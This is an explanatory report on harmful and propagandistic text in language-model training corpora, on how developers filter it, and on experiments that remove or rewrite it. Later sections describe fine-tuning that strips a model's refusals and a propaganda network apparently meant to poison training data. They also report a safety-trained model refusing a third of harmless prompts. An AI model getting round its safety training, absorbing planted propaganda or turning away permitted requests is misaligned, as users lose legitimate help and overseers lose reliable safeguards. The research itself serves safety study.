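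Crime guides can also be fluent. Toxic pages about illegal activity make up nearly the same share of all three corpora, which suggests that the filters remove them at about the same rate as pages in general. The ratio of toxic to topical pages in this category improves only because discussion of crime becomes more common. Toxic pages about self-inflicted harm make up a larger share of FineWeb than of the raw crawl, and in FineWeb they outnumber the topical pages. Advice on extreme dieting may survive filtering because it resembles ordinary health writing.

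The topical share doesn't measure how much text is prosocial, because most prosocial text never mentions a harm. A letter of apology, or a parent's account of why a child should return a lost wallet, would count as safe, along with shopping pages and football results. Mendu and colleagues' examples of topical pages include an encyclopedia's history of American riots and an explanation of ethical hacking, and neither has to teach anyone to be considerate. Some topical pages do, such as those of addiction recovery programmes. The ratio of topical to toxic pages therefore doesn't show whether good examples outnumber bad ones.

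A topical page may also contain much of the same information as a toxic one. A journalist's week-by-week account of a romance scam, for example, describes the scammer's method as well as the victim's losses. A model can clearly learn from it how the scam works and how to recognize similar ones, but the effect on the model's dispositions is harder to predict.

### Propaganda counted by source

No one appears to have published a count of the scam scripts, phishing text, manipulation advice or coercive persuasion in a training corpus. Propaganda has received more attention because researchers can count the pages of known outlets without judging each page.

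In 2023, the Washington Post ranked the 15 million websites in C4 by how much text they supplied. The Russian state broadcaster RT came 65th, the right-wing American site Breitbart 159th and the anti-immigration site VDARE 993rd. thinc.blog's *Climate Denial, Hate Sites Used to Train AI. What Could Go Wrong?* (2023) quotes the Post's ranks for the white supremacist forum Stormfront, at 27,505th, and for 4chan, at 4,339,889th. The Post also found sites that promote the QAnon and "pizzagate" conspiracy theories.

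A site can rank high in C4 and still supply very little of its text. According to Gizmodo, the largest site, Google Patents, supplies 0.46% of the tokens, and the second largest, Wikipedia, supplies 0.19%. RT must therefore supply less than 0.19%. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) found that his own blog ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens, or about 0.0001% of the total. Stormfront supplied more tokens than his blog, and 4chan supplied fewer.

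In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, for state media, which they define as outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. These outlets supplied between 0.2% and 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. The count includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, and Li and colleagues do not judge whether any article is true. Outlets under Russian state control supplied 8.26 million English pages, including some repeats because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl.

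Pages from government-controlled English state media rose modestly, from about 0.14% of the crawl in 2013 to 0.18% in 2025. These estimates come from multiplying state media's share of all pages, which fell from 0.36% to 0.19%, by the share of state media pages from government-controlled outlets, which rose from 39% to 93%. Li and colleagues attribute the last and steepest part of that rise to independent publishers blocking crawlers.

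*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found the same pattern among news sites in general. Of the outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check rates as highly factual, 55.4% block OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those it rates low. Highly factual outlets' share of FineWeb's tokens fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. The proportion of unreliable text to reliable reporting in training data can therefore grow even if nobody writes more unreliable text.

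State media makes up a larger share of the text in some languages because they have far less other text. It accounts for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, and controlled outlets produced more than half of those pages. Only 0.2% of the Chinese pages come from state media sites, but a search by web address misses official articles reprinted on other sites.

Hannah Waight and colleagues therefore matched the text itself. For *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a companion page to their 2026 paper in *Nature*, they broke each of the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open web corpus, into overlapping five-word sequences. They did the same for two collections of official text: newspaper articles that the state had scripted, and articles from a Communist Party study app. They then calculated the cosine similarity between documents,

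$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

where *a* and *b* are lists of how often each sequence occurs in the two documents. The result is 0 if they share no sequence and 1 if they are identical. The researchers counted 0.2 or more as a match. For two documents of equal length without internal repetition, that means sharing a fifth of their sequences. By this test 1.64% of the documents, or 3.1 million, matched official text. Among documents that mention the party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee, the rate reached 24%. An average over a whole corpus can therefore hide how much of the text on one subject comes from a single source.

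The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has a much smaller presence. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, counted about 40,000 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). Even if all of them were in one monthly crawl of 2 billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it.

A text's presence in Common Crawl also doesn't prove that a model trained on it. Common Crawl held at least 17 copies of an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, given the opening, completed the article almost word for word. In the same test, the model did not reproduce text from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Common Crawl saved several sites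 linked to Glassbridge, a network of firms that distributes Chinese state media, without their articles, because its software does not run the code that loads them.

Counts of disinformation sites depend heavily on which list is used. In October 2021, two commercial lists had 1,276 and 3,403 entries, according to *Domain-Level Detection and Disruption of Disinformation* (2022). Lists also go out of date. *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (2020) merged several into one list of 758 sites and found that 575 had already gone offline or changed their use. Coverage in Common Crawl is also uneven. *A Golden Age* (2023), a study of links between conspiracy sites and other media, found that 309 small conspiracy domains were missing from the crawl.

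A page's classification can change without any change to its text. In 2025, the State Media Monitor, the database that Li and colleagues used, moved the parent agency of Voice of America from "independent" to "controlled". This reclassified about 9 million English pages, including articles written years earlier.

### Why manipulation is hard to count

There is no list of outlets known for manipulation, so an auditor would have to judge the pages themselves. This is difficult partly because the text may not reveal the author's intent. *Before & After* (2024), a study of how misinformation sites earn advertising money, distinguishes disinformation, which is deliberate, from misinformation, which people may spread in good faith. The study leaves out the question of deliberate deceit because it is so hard to prove. Two pages recommending the same useless cancer cure can be identical even if only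 one author believes in it.

Intent is just as uncertain when propaganda may be aimed at language models. DFRLab considers the Pravda network almost certainly an attempt to influence them. Waight and colleagues, in the Good Authority article *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, report no evidence that governments had this aim in the past. Official text written for citizens may have entered the training corpora simply because there was so much of it.

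Context matters as much. A scammer might ask "How is your knee this morning?" to gain a victim's trust, using the same words a friend would use out of kindness. Phishing researchers avoid this problem by starting with messages already known to be fraudulent. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) draws on 3.8 million emails from an industry coalition, of which 2.9 million were usable. A web corpus has no such labels and contains few private emails.

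Fiction is as hard to classify here as it is in audits of toxicity. An auditor who labels a con artist's pitch in a novel as harmful will probably overcount, but one who exempts all fiction will miss stories that present cruelty as clever.

Much advice about influencing people has honest and dishonest uses. A negotiation course may teach students to ask about the other side's fears, and a sales manual may recommend mentioning a deadline. A scam guide can contain the same sentences. Whether a deadline is manipulative depends largely on whether it is real, and a reader may not be able to tell that from the page.

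Auditors could instead count propaganda techniques. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) compares an influence campaign with the mainstream press on vagueness, subjectivity and lack of sources. Toxicity scores don't measure any of these. But an honest personal blog can have all three, and a charity appeal may use emotional language for a good cause. The techniques are also hard to detect. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) tested language models on six techniques, and none of the models beat an older, specially trained detector at finding loaded language, attempts to cast doubt, or exaggeration and minimisation.

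The general systems for sorting training data have no category for manipulation. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. The closest format is "Spam / Ads", but a well-written fraud guide would fit better under "Tutorial", which also includes cooking recipes. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to annotate more than three billion documents on 18 properties. These include commercial bias and content safety, but not whether a page deceives its readers or teaches them to deceive others.

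Even with a good definition, counting the pages that teach manipulation would take a lot of work if they are rare. If they make up one page in a thousand, a random sample of 10,000 pages would contain only about ten, and a detector's false alarms could easily outnumber them. Mendu and colleagues had a similar problem when they assembled their test set. They first used a deliberately broad prompt to reduce a million pages to about 50,000 candidates, then had experts label a selection. An auditor could use the same two steps to estimate the amount of manipulation advice if the experts also checked a sample of the pages the broad prompt had rejected.

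## What developers filter out, and what released models still produce

Developers disagree about whether harmful text should be removed from training data. Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known language models with training data from 2018 to 2022. The developers of all 17 filtered for quality, but only four used a toxicity filter. Those who have filtered for toxicity have used quite different methods, partly because an audit found that C4's blocklist removed medical, legal and minority writing along with pornography.

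### What C4's blocklist removed

The stock photo company Shutterstock first compiled the list to keep offensive words out of its search suggestions. It contains slurs, but also words such as "sex" and "porn". Leaving "sex" out of search suggestions does little harm, but removing every page that contains the word from a corpus also removes a lot of ordinary writing about health and law.

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 documents that the list had removed and used an algorithm to sort them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The remaining 69% of documents may still include harmful text, since a document about politics can be full of slurs.

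Among identity terms, words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were the most strongly associated with removal, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed documents and judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these inoffensive documents discussed same-sex marriage or dating. In this small sample, the blocklist mostly removed what it was meant to remove, but up to about a third of the removals were mistakes.

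The differences between varieties of English were larger. Dodge and colleagues classified the documents with a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% in other varieties. Part of the gap may come from the program, because web pages that resemble tweets are likely to be informal, and informal writing contains more swearing. But the list also includes a reclaimed slur that people find less offensive from a Black speaker, and the blocklist removes documents containing it regardless of who is speaking.

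Only about 255,000 documents in the finished C4, or 0.07%, are in African American English. The blocklist removed 42% of such documents, so it must have deleted roughly another 185,000. Losses like this can affect a model's abilities. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that common methods of making a model less toxic also made it worse at completing text in African American English.

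Later audits suggest that the bias depends heavily on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to sentences from Common Crawl that name real people. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. Perspective removed about 0.1% of each. A quality filter that favours text resembling WebText removed far more sentences and had the opposite bias, removing 33% of those naming Western women and 45% of those naming Western men.

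*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters flagged. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The sample contains only flagged sentences, so these percentages don't apply to all such sentences on the web. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure probably exaggerates the filters' errors, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and other safety systems disagreed.

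### Other filters, and the choice not to filter

Several developers changed their methods in response to the C4 audit. For its language model Gopher, Google's sister company DeepMind replaced the word list with SafeSearch, the system that hides explicit results in Google's search engine. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) cites Dodge and colleagues' finding about minority groups as the reason. A politely written scam guide would presumably pass SafeSearch because it isn't explicit.

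The developers of Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, filtered out adult pages by web address alone, without looking at the text. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), they banned 4.6 million domains and scored other addresses by the words in them. They wanted to avoid deleting legal and medical pages, as C4's word list had done, and writing by minorities, which classifiers tend to flag. But it is hard to tell from an address whether a page on an ordinary news site contains a hateful comment.

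Other developers kept the toxicity classifier but tried to apply it more carefully. The Allen Institute for AI used one simple classifier for hate and another for sexual content to filter Dolma, its open corpus, and checked for bias between dialects. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (2024) proposes scoring every sentence and dropping a document only if a certain percentage of its sentences score too high, so that a long document is not deleted for one insult.

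Google's conversational model LaMDA is a less clear case. Longpre and colleagues list it as having a classifier-based toxicity filter, but the safety classifier that *LaMDA* (2022) describes was applied after pretraining, when the model had already been trained on much of what it later learned to reject. Developers used judgments from paid raters to train the model to rate replies for safety and quality. They then had it score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from its own pretraining data, and fine-tuned it on the 800,000 that passed. They also used the model's safety ratings to block unsafe replies to users.

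Meta did not filter toxic text out of the training corpus for Llama 2, though it may have removed some by excluding sites with a lot of personal information. *Llama 2* (2023) gives three reasons for leaving it in: unfiltered data make a model more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, carry less risk of erasing some groups of people, and allow safety training to work with fewer examples. The first and third reasons amount to a claim that training on abusive text helps a model recognize abuse without making its behavior harder to correct. Meta cites earlier studies for this and reports the same result in its own models.

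Meta also reported that about 0.2% of the English documents in the corpus were toxic. This is far below most estimates for web text, and the scoring method is a likely reason. Meta scored each line of a document with a version of HateBERT, a classifier built from posts in banned Reddit communities, and then averaged the scores. If one line in a 20-line document scores 0.95 and the others score 0.02, the average is 0.07, well under the 0.5 cut-off. Elazar and colleagues count a document as toxic if even one sentence is flagged, so their rule would include this one.

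### What developers disclose now

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their data. They found eight strategies for keeping out harmful text, from word lists to having people choose the websites. They found no strategy mentioned for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and Mixtral. Descriptions had also become vaguer over time. In its report on Gemma, for example, Google mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers" that remove harmful or low-quality content.

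Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, is an exception. Its developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, published the classifiers, and removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest scores (*Apertus* (2025)). This method removes the same proportion from a language with little toxic text as from one with a lot. Mendu and colleagues counted nearly three times as many topical pages as toxic ones in FineWeb, one of the two corpora that Apertus's developers filtered. If the classifier confuses the two, even a 5% cut could leave many toxic pages in place.

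The filters for Beam, a model released in November 2026, cover less. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers filtered out sexually explicit text and sensitive personal data, and left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future models. They relied on post-training for much of the rest, training a separate model specifically for safety and then transferring its behaviour to Beam.

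Leading closed developers publish less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card from June 2026, mentions filtering methods "including deduplication and classification", a phrase that doesn't specify what the classifiers look for. Anthropic describes the data for its later Claude Sonnet 5.5 in similarly general terms.

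OpenAI was more specific in its system card for GPT-4o, an earlier model, where it listed hateful content, violence, child sexual abuse material and information about weapons of mass destruction as targets of its filters. It added that most of the effective safety work happens after pretraining, because filters can't deal with harms that depend on context. OpenAI now seems to give the data more weight. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Since OpenAI changed both, we can't tell from the improvement how much the data contributed.

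Even a fully disclosed filter may cover only some kinds of harm. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues took 257,210 sentences that had passed all four of their filters and ran them through three guardrails, which are classifiers that check what users ask a deployed model and what it answers. Each guardrail classified between 1.5% and 4.2% of the sentences as unsafe. Among those flagged by Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the most common category was non-violent illegal acts, which would include fraud.

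### What base models write on their own

Gehman and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether toxic text reappears in what models write. They first had five models generate 10,000 passages each, of up to 20 tokens, with no prompt except the marker that starts a new text. They then drew random batches of these passages and averaged the highest toxicity score from each batch. This average was above 0.5 for every model with batches of 100 passages, and above 0.9 for most models with batches of 1,000.

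A maximum grows with the number of tries, so it makes toxic output seem more common than it is. GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic passage in 25 unprompted attempts. If p is the share of its passages that are toxic, then

$$1-(1-p)^{25} = 0.33$$

and p is about 1.6%. Perspective had flagged 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's corpus. Whole documents and passages of 20 tokens are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign here that the model was more toxic than its training data.

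In the second part of the test, Gehman and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText and had them continue each one 25 times. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

| Model | After a non-toxic opening | After a toxic opening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL | 50% | 85% |
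| CTRL-WIKI | 44% | 82% |

A 50% chance of at least one toxic output in 25 attempts corresponds to 2.7% per attempt if every opening is equally risky. Openings vary, so the average rate per attempt is higher, but it could still be far below 50%.

At least a third of the "non-toxic" openings must have come from sentences that were toxic as a whole. Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so half of the full sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only about 22,000 of the first halves did. Some openings break off just before the insult, at a phrase such as "full of". A model that has learned how people finish such sentences will often finish them rudely.

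CTRL-WIKI is CTRL, a model from the software company Salesforce, run with a marker that asks for text in the style of Wikipedia. Gehman and colleagues describe it as trained only on Wikipedia, but CTRL had also trained on web text. Their result shows that asking for an encyclopedic style does little to prevent toxic continuations of a suggestive opening. We can't infer from it what a model trained only on Wikipedia would write, or that a very clean corpus would hardly reduce toxicity.

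### HAVOC and harms other than abuse

To test for harms that Perspective misses, Mendu and colleagues built HAVOC, a set of 10,376 openings from web pages that covers all five of their categories. They had six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families continue each opening for 200 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. GPT-4 Omni then labelled each opening and its completion together.

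On average, 26.7% of the results were toxic. The rate was 76% when the opening was toxic and 12.3% when it was not. By these rates, about 23% of the openings were toxic, and they produced nearly two thirds of the toxic results. Sexual content was the most common kind, at 8.0% of all results, followed by self-inflicted harm at 6.3%. Hate and violence, the main concern of most toxicity filters, were the least common at 3.7%.

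The 76% figure is hard to interpret because each label covers both the opening and the model's continuation. If the opening is a guide to extreme dieting, the whole text may be labelled toxic even when the model adds only a harmless sentence. A model could avoid the toxic label by changing the tone. In one example, the opening told the reader to trick a man with a fake pregnancy test, and a Gemma model continued with a warning about the damage this could do. GPT-4 Omni labelled the combined text topical rather than toxic.

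The rate after non-toxic openings, 12.3%, is better evidence of what the models add, but it is not the rate for ordinary web pages, because Mendu and colleagues had a language model cut each passage at the point most likely to lead to toxic text. Some labels also look wrong. One model followed the claim that microwaves damage DNA with an irrelevant remark about European women being reserved, and GPT-4 Omni labelled the result toxic.

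### Current assistants

Most people use assistants, whose post-training usually makes toxic output rarer. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) reports toxic output rates of 7.8% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 4.1% for Meta's assistant version. For Llama 2 7B, the rates were 9.3% and 6.3%.

No comparable rate from 2026 appears to exist for the leading assistants. Their developers now report mainly on how assistants handle harmful requests. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model performs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on prompts about prohibited uses, users' wellbeing and bias, and tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation. Such results show how the assistant tends to behave, which matters most to users, but they are poor evidence about the corpus, because an assistant can refuse to write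 a scam email even if its base model would readily complete one.

### Why observation cannot isolate the corpus

A base model that continues a racist rant with more racism is predicting accurately, so we would expect any competent base model that has seen some toxic text to continue toxic openings with toxic text often. Openings that suit a civil continuation equally well would be more informative, but RealToxicityPrompts and HAVOC are both weighted towards openings that lead towards harm.

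Comparing models raises a different problem because they differ in more than their data. GPT-1 was the most toxic of the five models Gehman and colleagues tested, and they suggest that the novels in its corpus are the reason. This is plausible because Perspective flagged many sentences in those novels, but GPT-1 also differs from the other models in age and from most of them in size.

Comparing the toxicity of released models can be a misleading way to judge data filtering, as Meta's results for Llama 2 show. Meta measured how often base models produced toxic completions to ToxiGen prompts, which are about minority groups. The rates for the four sizes of Llama 2 ranged from 21% to 26%, although all four trained on the same corpus. The smaller Falcon model had a rate of 14.5% and the larger one had a rate of 23.4%, although the larger model's data came mostly from the same web corpus as the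 smaller one's. Meta speculated that Llama 2 did no better than its rivals because Meta had not filtered its data aggressively. A comparison with only the smaller Falcon might seem to support that explanation, but the larger Falcon's rate was within Llama 2's range.

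## Experiments that remove or rewrite harmful text before training

To isolate the effect of a filter, experimenters make a filtered copy of a corpus and train the same kind of model on each version with the same settings. If the two models behave differently, the filter is the likely cause. But chance also affects the results, and few teams can afford to repeat a training run.

### What a toxicity filter changes

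Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile. For some versions, they removed every document above a chosen Perspective score. They measured how much toxic text each model generated before any fine-tuning, and how well it recognized toxic text after fine-tuning. To measure general ability, they fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on nearly 30 question-answering datasets.

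The table gives the results for C4. The third column shows how many of the non-toxic RealToxicityPrompts openings led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The last three columns show the percentage change from the unfiltered model, averaged over several tests.

| Documents removed | Text left | Non-toxic openings with a toxic continuation | Toxic generation | Recognition | Question answering |
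|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | 41.9% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Score below 0.06 | 92.2% | 49.6% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

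Stricter filters lowered all three measures. With a cut-off of 0.5, the models' toxic generation fell by about a third, while their ability to recognise toxicity fell by less than 2%. The larger drop in generation counts against the idea that toxic text mainly teaches models to recognise toxicity.

But the tests probably exaggerate the contrast. Fine-tuning on labelled examples teaches recognition directly, so it can make up for much of what a filtered model missed in pretraining, whereas the generation test involved no such training. Perspective also selected the documents to remove and scored the output. A model trained on text that Perspective rates as non-toxic may learn to avoid swearing but still be hostile in polite language.

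The larger loss of recognition at 0.3 comes mostly from DynaHate, a collection of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on DynaHate's fourth round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on Social Bias Frames, which tests for offensive posts and stereotypes, fell only from 91.2 to 89.4. Pretraining on toxic text may therefore matter most for the cases that are hardest to recognise.

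For the last row of the table, Longpre and colleagues reversed the filter and removed the least toxic 8% of the text. The resulting model was the best at recognising toxicity and the most likely to produce it. They recommend this inverse filter to developers who want a model for content moderation.

None of the filters came close to eliminating toxic output. Even after the strictest one, the model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 55% of the toxic openings.

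### Lost text as a rival explanation

Filtering also leaves a model with less text, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the drop in question-answering performance. They trained every model for the same number of steps, but the filtered models had a less varied corpus.

The loss of text can't fully explain why toxicity filtering hurt question answering, because the strictest quality filter removed 54% of C4 and still improved question answering by 0.7% and recognition by 1.8%. The kind of text removed matters too. Removing books, which made up 7% of the Pile's text, lowered question answering by 2.7%, as much as the strictest toxicity filter did on C4. Books tend to have high toxicity scores, so a toxicity filter probably discards much useful writing.

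The quality filters unexpectedly raised toxic generation by 7% to 11%. This may be partly because toxic documents in C4 tend to have high quality scores, so a quality filter removes fewer of them. But removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%, which this explanation does not predict. Some of the increase may be noise. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for a model trained on all of C4, and using the other set as the baseline shrinks the increase to 3% to 6%. This discrepancy matters little for the strict toxicity filters, which had much larger effects.

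Minder and colleagues controlled for lost text more carefully in a larger experiment, using 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. They left the harmful documents in the training batches but excluded them from the loss, so the filtered model processed the same batches as the unfiltered one but was never trained to predict harmful text. Both models then received the same post-training. In a test with moral dilemmas, both ranked the values of learning and creativity highest.

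Adding text had a much larger effect. Minder and colleagues trained another model with short first-person reflections inserted throughout pretraining. A language model wrote these reflections on about a tenth of the documents, guided by a written list of principles. The resulting model ranked truthfulness and justice first and chose the risky option in the dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model. In smaller models, the reflections worked less well when the researchers attached them only to harmful documents or only to harmless ones.

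The test measured which of two answers a model assigned a higher probability, which is weaker evidence of a disposition than its behavior when it can act. The improvement on the dilemmas also depended on post-training conversations written in the same reflective voice. Even so, adding about 0.55% of tokens changed the model's choices, and removing 5.5% had no comparable effect.

How much filtering hurts a model may also depend on scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that models with little training did worse on unfiltered Common Crawl, but that large models benefited from it if they trained for long enough. That experiment tested low-quality text rather than harmful text. If the same is true of toxic text, filtering it out could hurt a large model more than a small one, particularly when good text is scarce.

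### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can replace harmful pages with more useful text instead of deleting them. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They first scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Two classifiers scored each page, and the researchers used the higher score because they cared most about catching unsafe text.

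They then had Meta's Llama 3.1 produce three kinds of new text:

- It rewrote pages with scores from 1 to 3 to explain the harm and its context, for instance as a podcast or a classroom lesson. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism.
- It turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. A guide to romance scams, for example, might become a dialogue in which someone asks for help writing to a victim.
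- It turned these dialogues into articles about the ethics of the behaviour, which Maini and colleagues call "moral education".

All the models then went through the same basic post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety, and then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils.

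| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these, with warning tags | about 8% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model more likely to fulfil harmful requests. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model cannot learn how to respond to unsafe behaviour it has never encountered. The training data's loss of variety may also explain the result. The classifiers often gave safe pages a score above 0, so the filter must have removed many harmless pages, probably including many about crime, illness and conflict. A model trained on little text about these subjects may be worse at recognising why a request is harmful.

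General benchmarks show no sign of such a loss. The safest-only model averaged 42.7% on nine tests, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on raw text. But the tests cover subjects such as science, mathematics and common sense, and include little about how people treat one another. The increase of five percentage points is also so small that repeating the experiment might not reproduce it.

The rewritten pages lowered the rate by about ten points. Either explanation fits this result, because the pages restored both the sensitive subjects and an account of the harm.

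The refusals lowered it by another 8.5 points, which is not surprising, because they closely resemble the test. In both, someone asks for something harmful and the right response is to decline. Adding refusals amounts to starting safety training earlier, and it is weak evidence of what models learn from ordinary web text. The moral education articles are better evidence that prosocial text can affect behaviour, since they are not written as conversations. Maini and colleagues describe the gain from these articles as the largest, but at 5.1 points it was smaller than the previous two.

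To add the warning tags, the researchers inserted a special marker at random positions in unsafe passages, so that the model learned to expect it near harmful text. As the model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam considers several possible continuations at each step, discards the half after which the marker is most likely, and keeps the most probable of the rest. When the researchers introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30%, nearly four times as high as with tags in pretraining.

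The model with the lowest rate was trained on harmful text tagged with a warning. It is unclear whether deleting the original pages helped at all, because the series does not include a model trained on raw web text together with the refusals and moral education.

Some of the improvement may come from refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Maini and colleagues found little sign of this when they tried 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Minder and colleagues used different tests and found that SafeLM, the model released with *Safety Pretraining*, refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, while their own models of the same size refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, the resulting model refused 17.3% of harmless prompts but fulfilled more harmful requests than SafeLM.

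### Differences that safety tuning hides

Before any post-training, Maini and colleagues gave the base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The standard model completed 44% of them harmfully, and the safety-pretrained model 11%. After post-training with refusals, the difference almost disappeared. The researchers describe all the rates at this stage as near zero, though they also say that the standard model's rate later nearly quadrupled, which implies that it was about 10%. A developer who tested the models only at this stage would have concluded that the pretraining data made almost no difference, but the mathematics training then brought the difference back.

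A likely reason is that safety tuning teaches a model to refuse but does not remove the tendencies it learned in pretraining. The mathematics problems contain no refusals, so training on them gradually weakens the habit of refusing, and those tendencies again have more influence on the model's behaviour.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators. Removing unsafe images from the pretraining data made unsafe output less common but did not eliminate it. Later fine-tuning on only safe images made unsafe output more common in every model, including those pretrained on filtered data.

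SafeLM's protection may not last long when someone deliberately tries to remove it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful requests paired with answers that fulfilled them. Both SafeLM and an ordinary safety-tuned model then fulfilled more than 75% of the harmful requests in a separate test. With SafeBeam, SafeLM still fulfilled more than 60%.

Even harmless training can weaken refusals. After Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, the attack success rate on one set of direct requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Models trained on reflections from the start had no clear advantage. They kept their lead in the moral dilemmas, though, so their preferences between values seem to have lasted better than their refusals.

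Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training prevented the damage, keeping the rate at about 2% for every model. A company that controls the fine-tuning can easily do this, but people who download a model can fine-tune it however they like.

### Removing knowledge and removing dispositions

Filtering has been much more durable when it aims to remove specialist knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about a specialist area of biology that could help people cause harm. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and measured their knowledge with a public multiple-choice test.

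In pretraining, the researchers removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms, or 8.4% of the documents. For one model, they used a more selective filter in the final phase of training, where a classifier checked the documents that the list had flagged. They compared this model with an unfiltered one, after dropping test questions that a model could answer by exploiting patterns in the options. The filtered model scored 33.9% on the remaining questions and the unfiltered model scored 43.6%, where guessing would give 25%. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the scores were 44.7% and 45.7%.

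The filtered model might have done badly just because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained both models on nearly 99,000 such questions about other subjects. Each improved by about two points on the biology test, so the gap remained.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about the removed subject. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. But they could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering would not prevent a model that can search the web from finding and using it.

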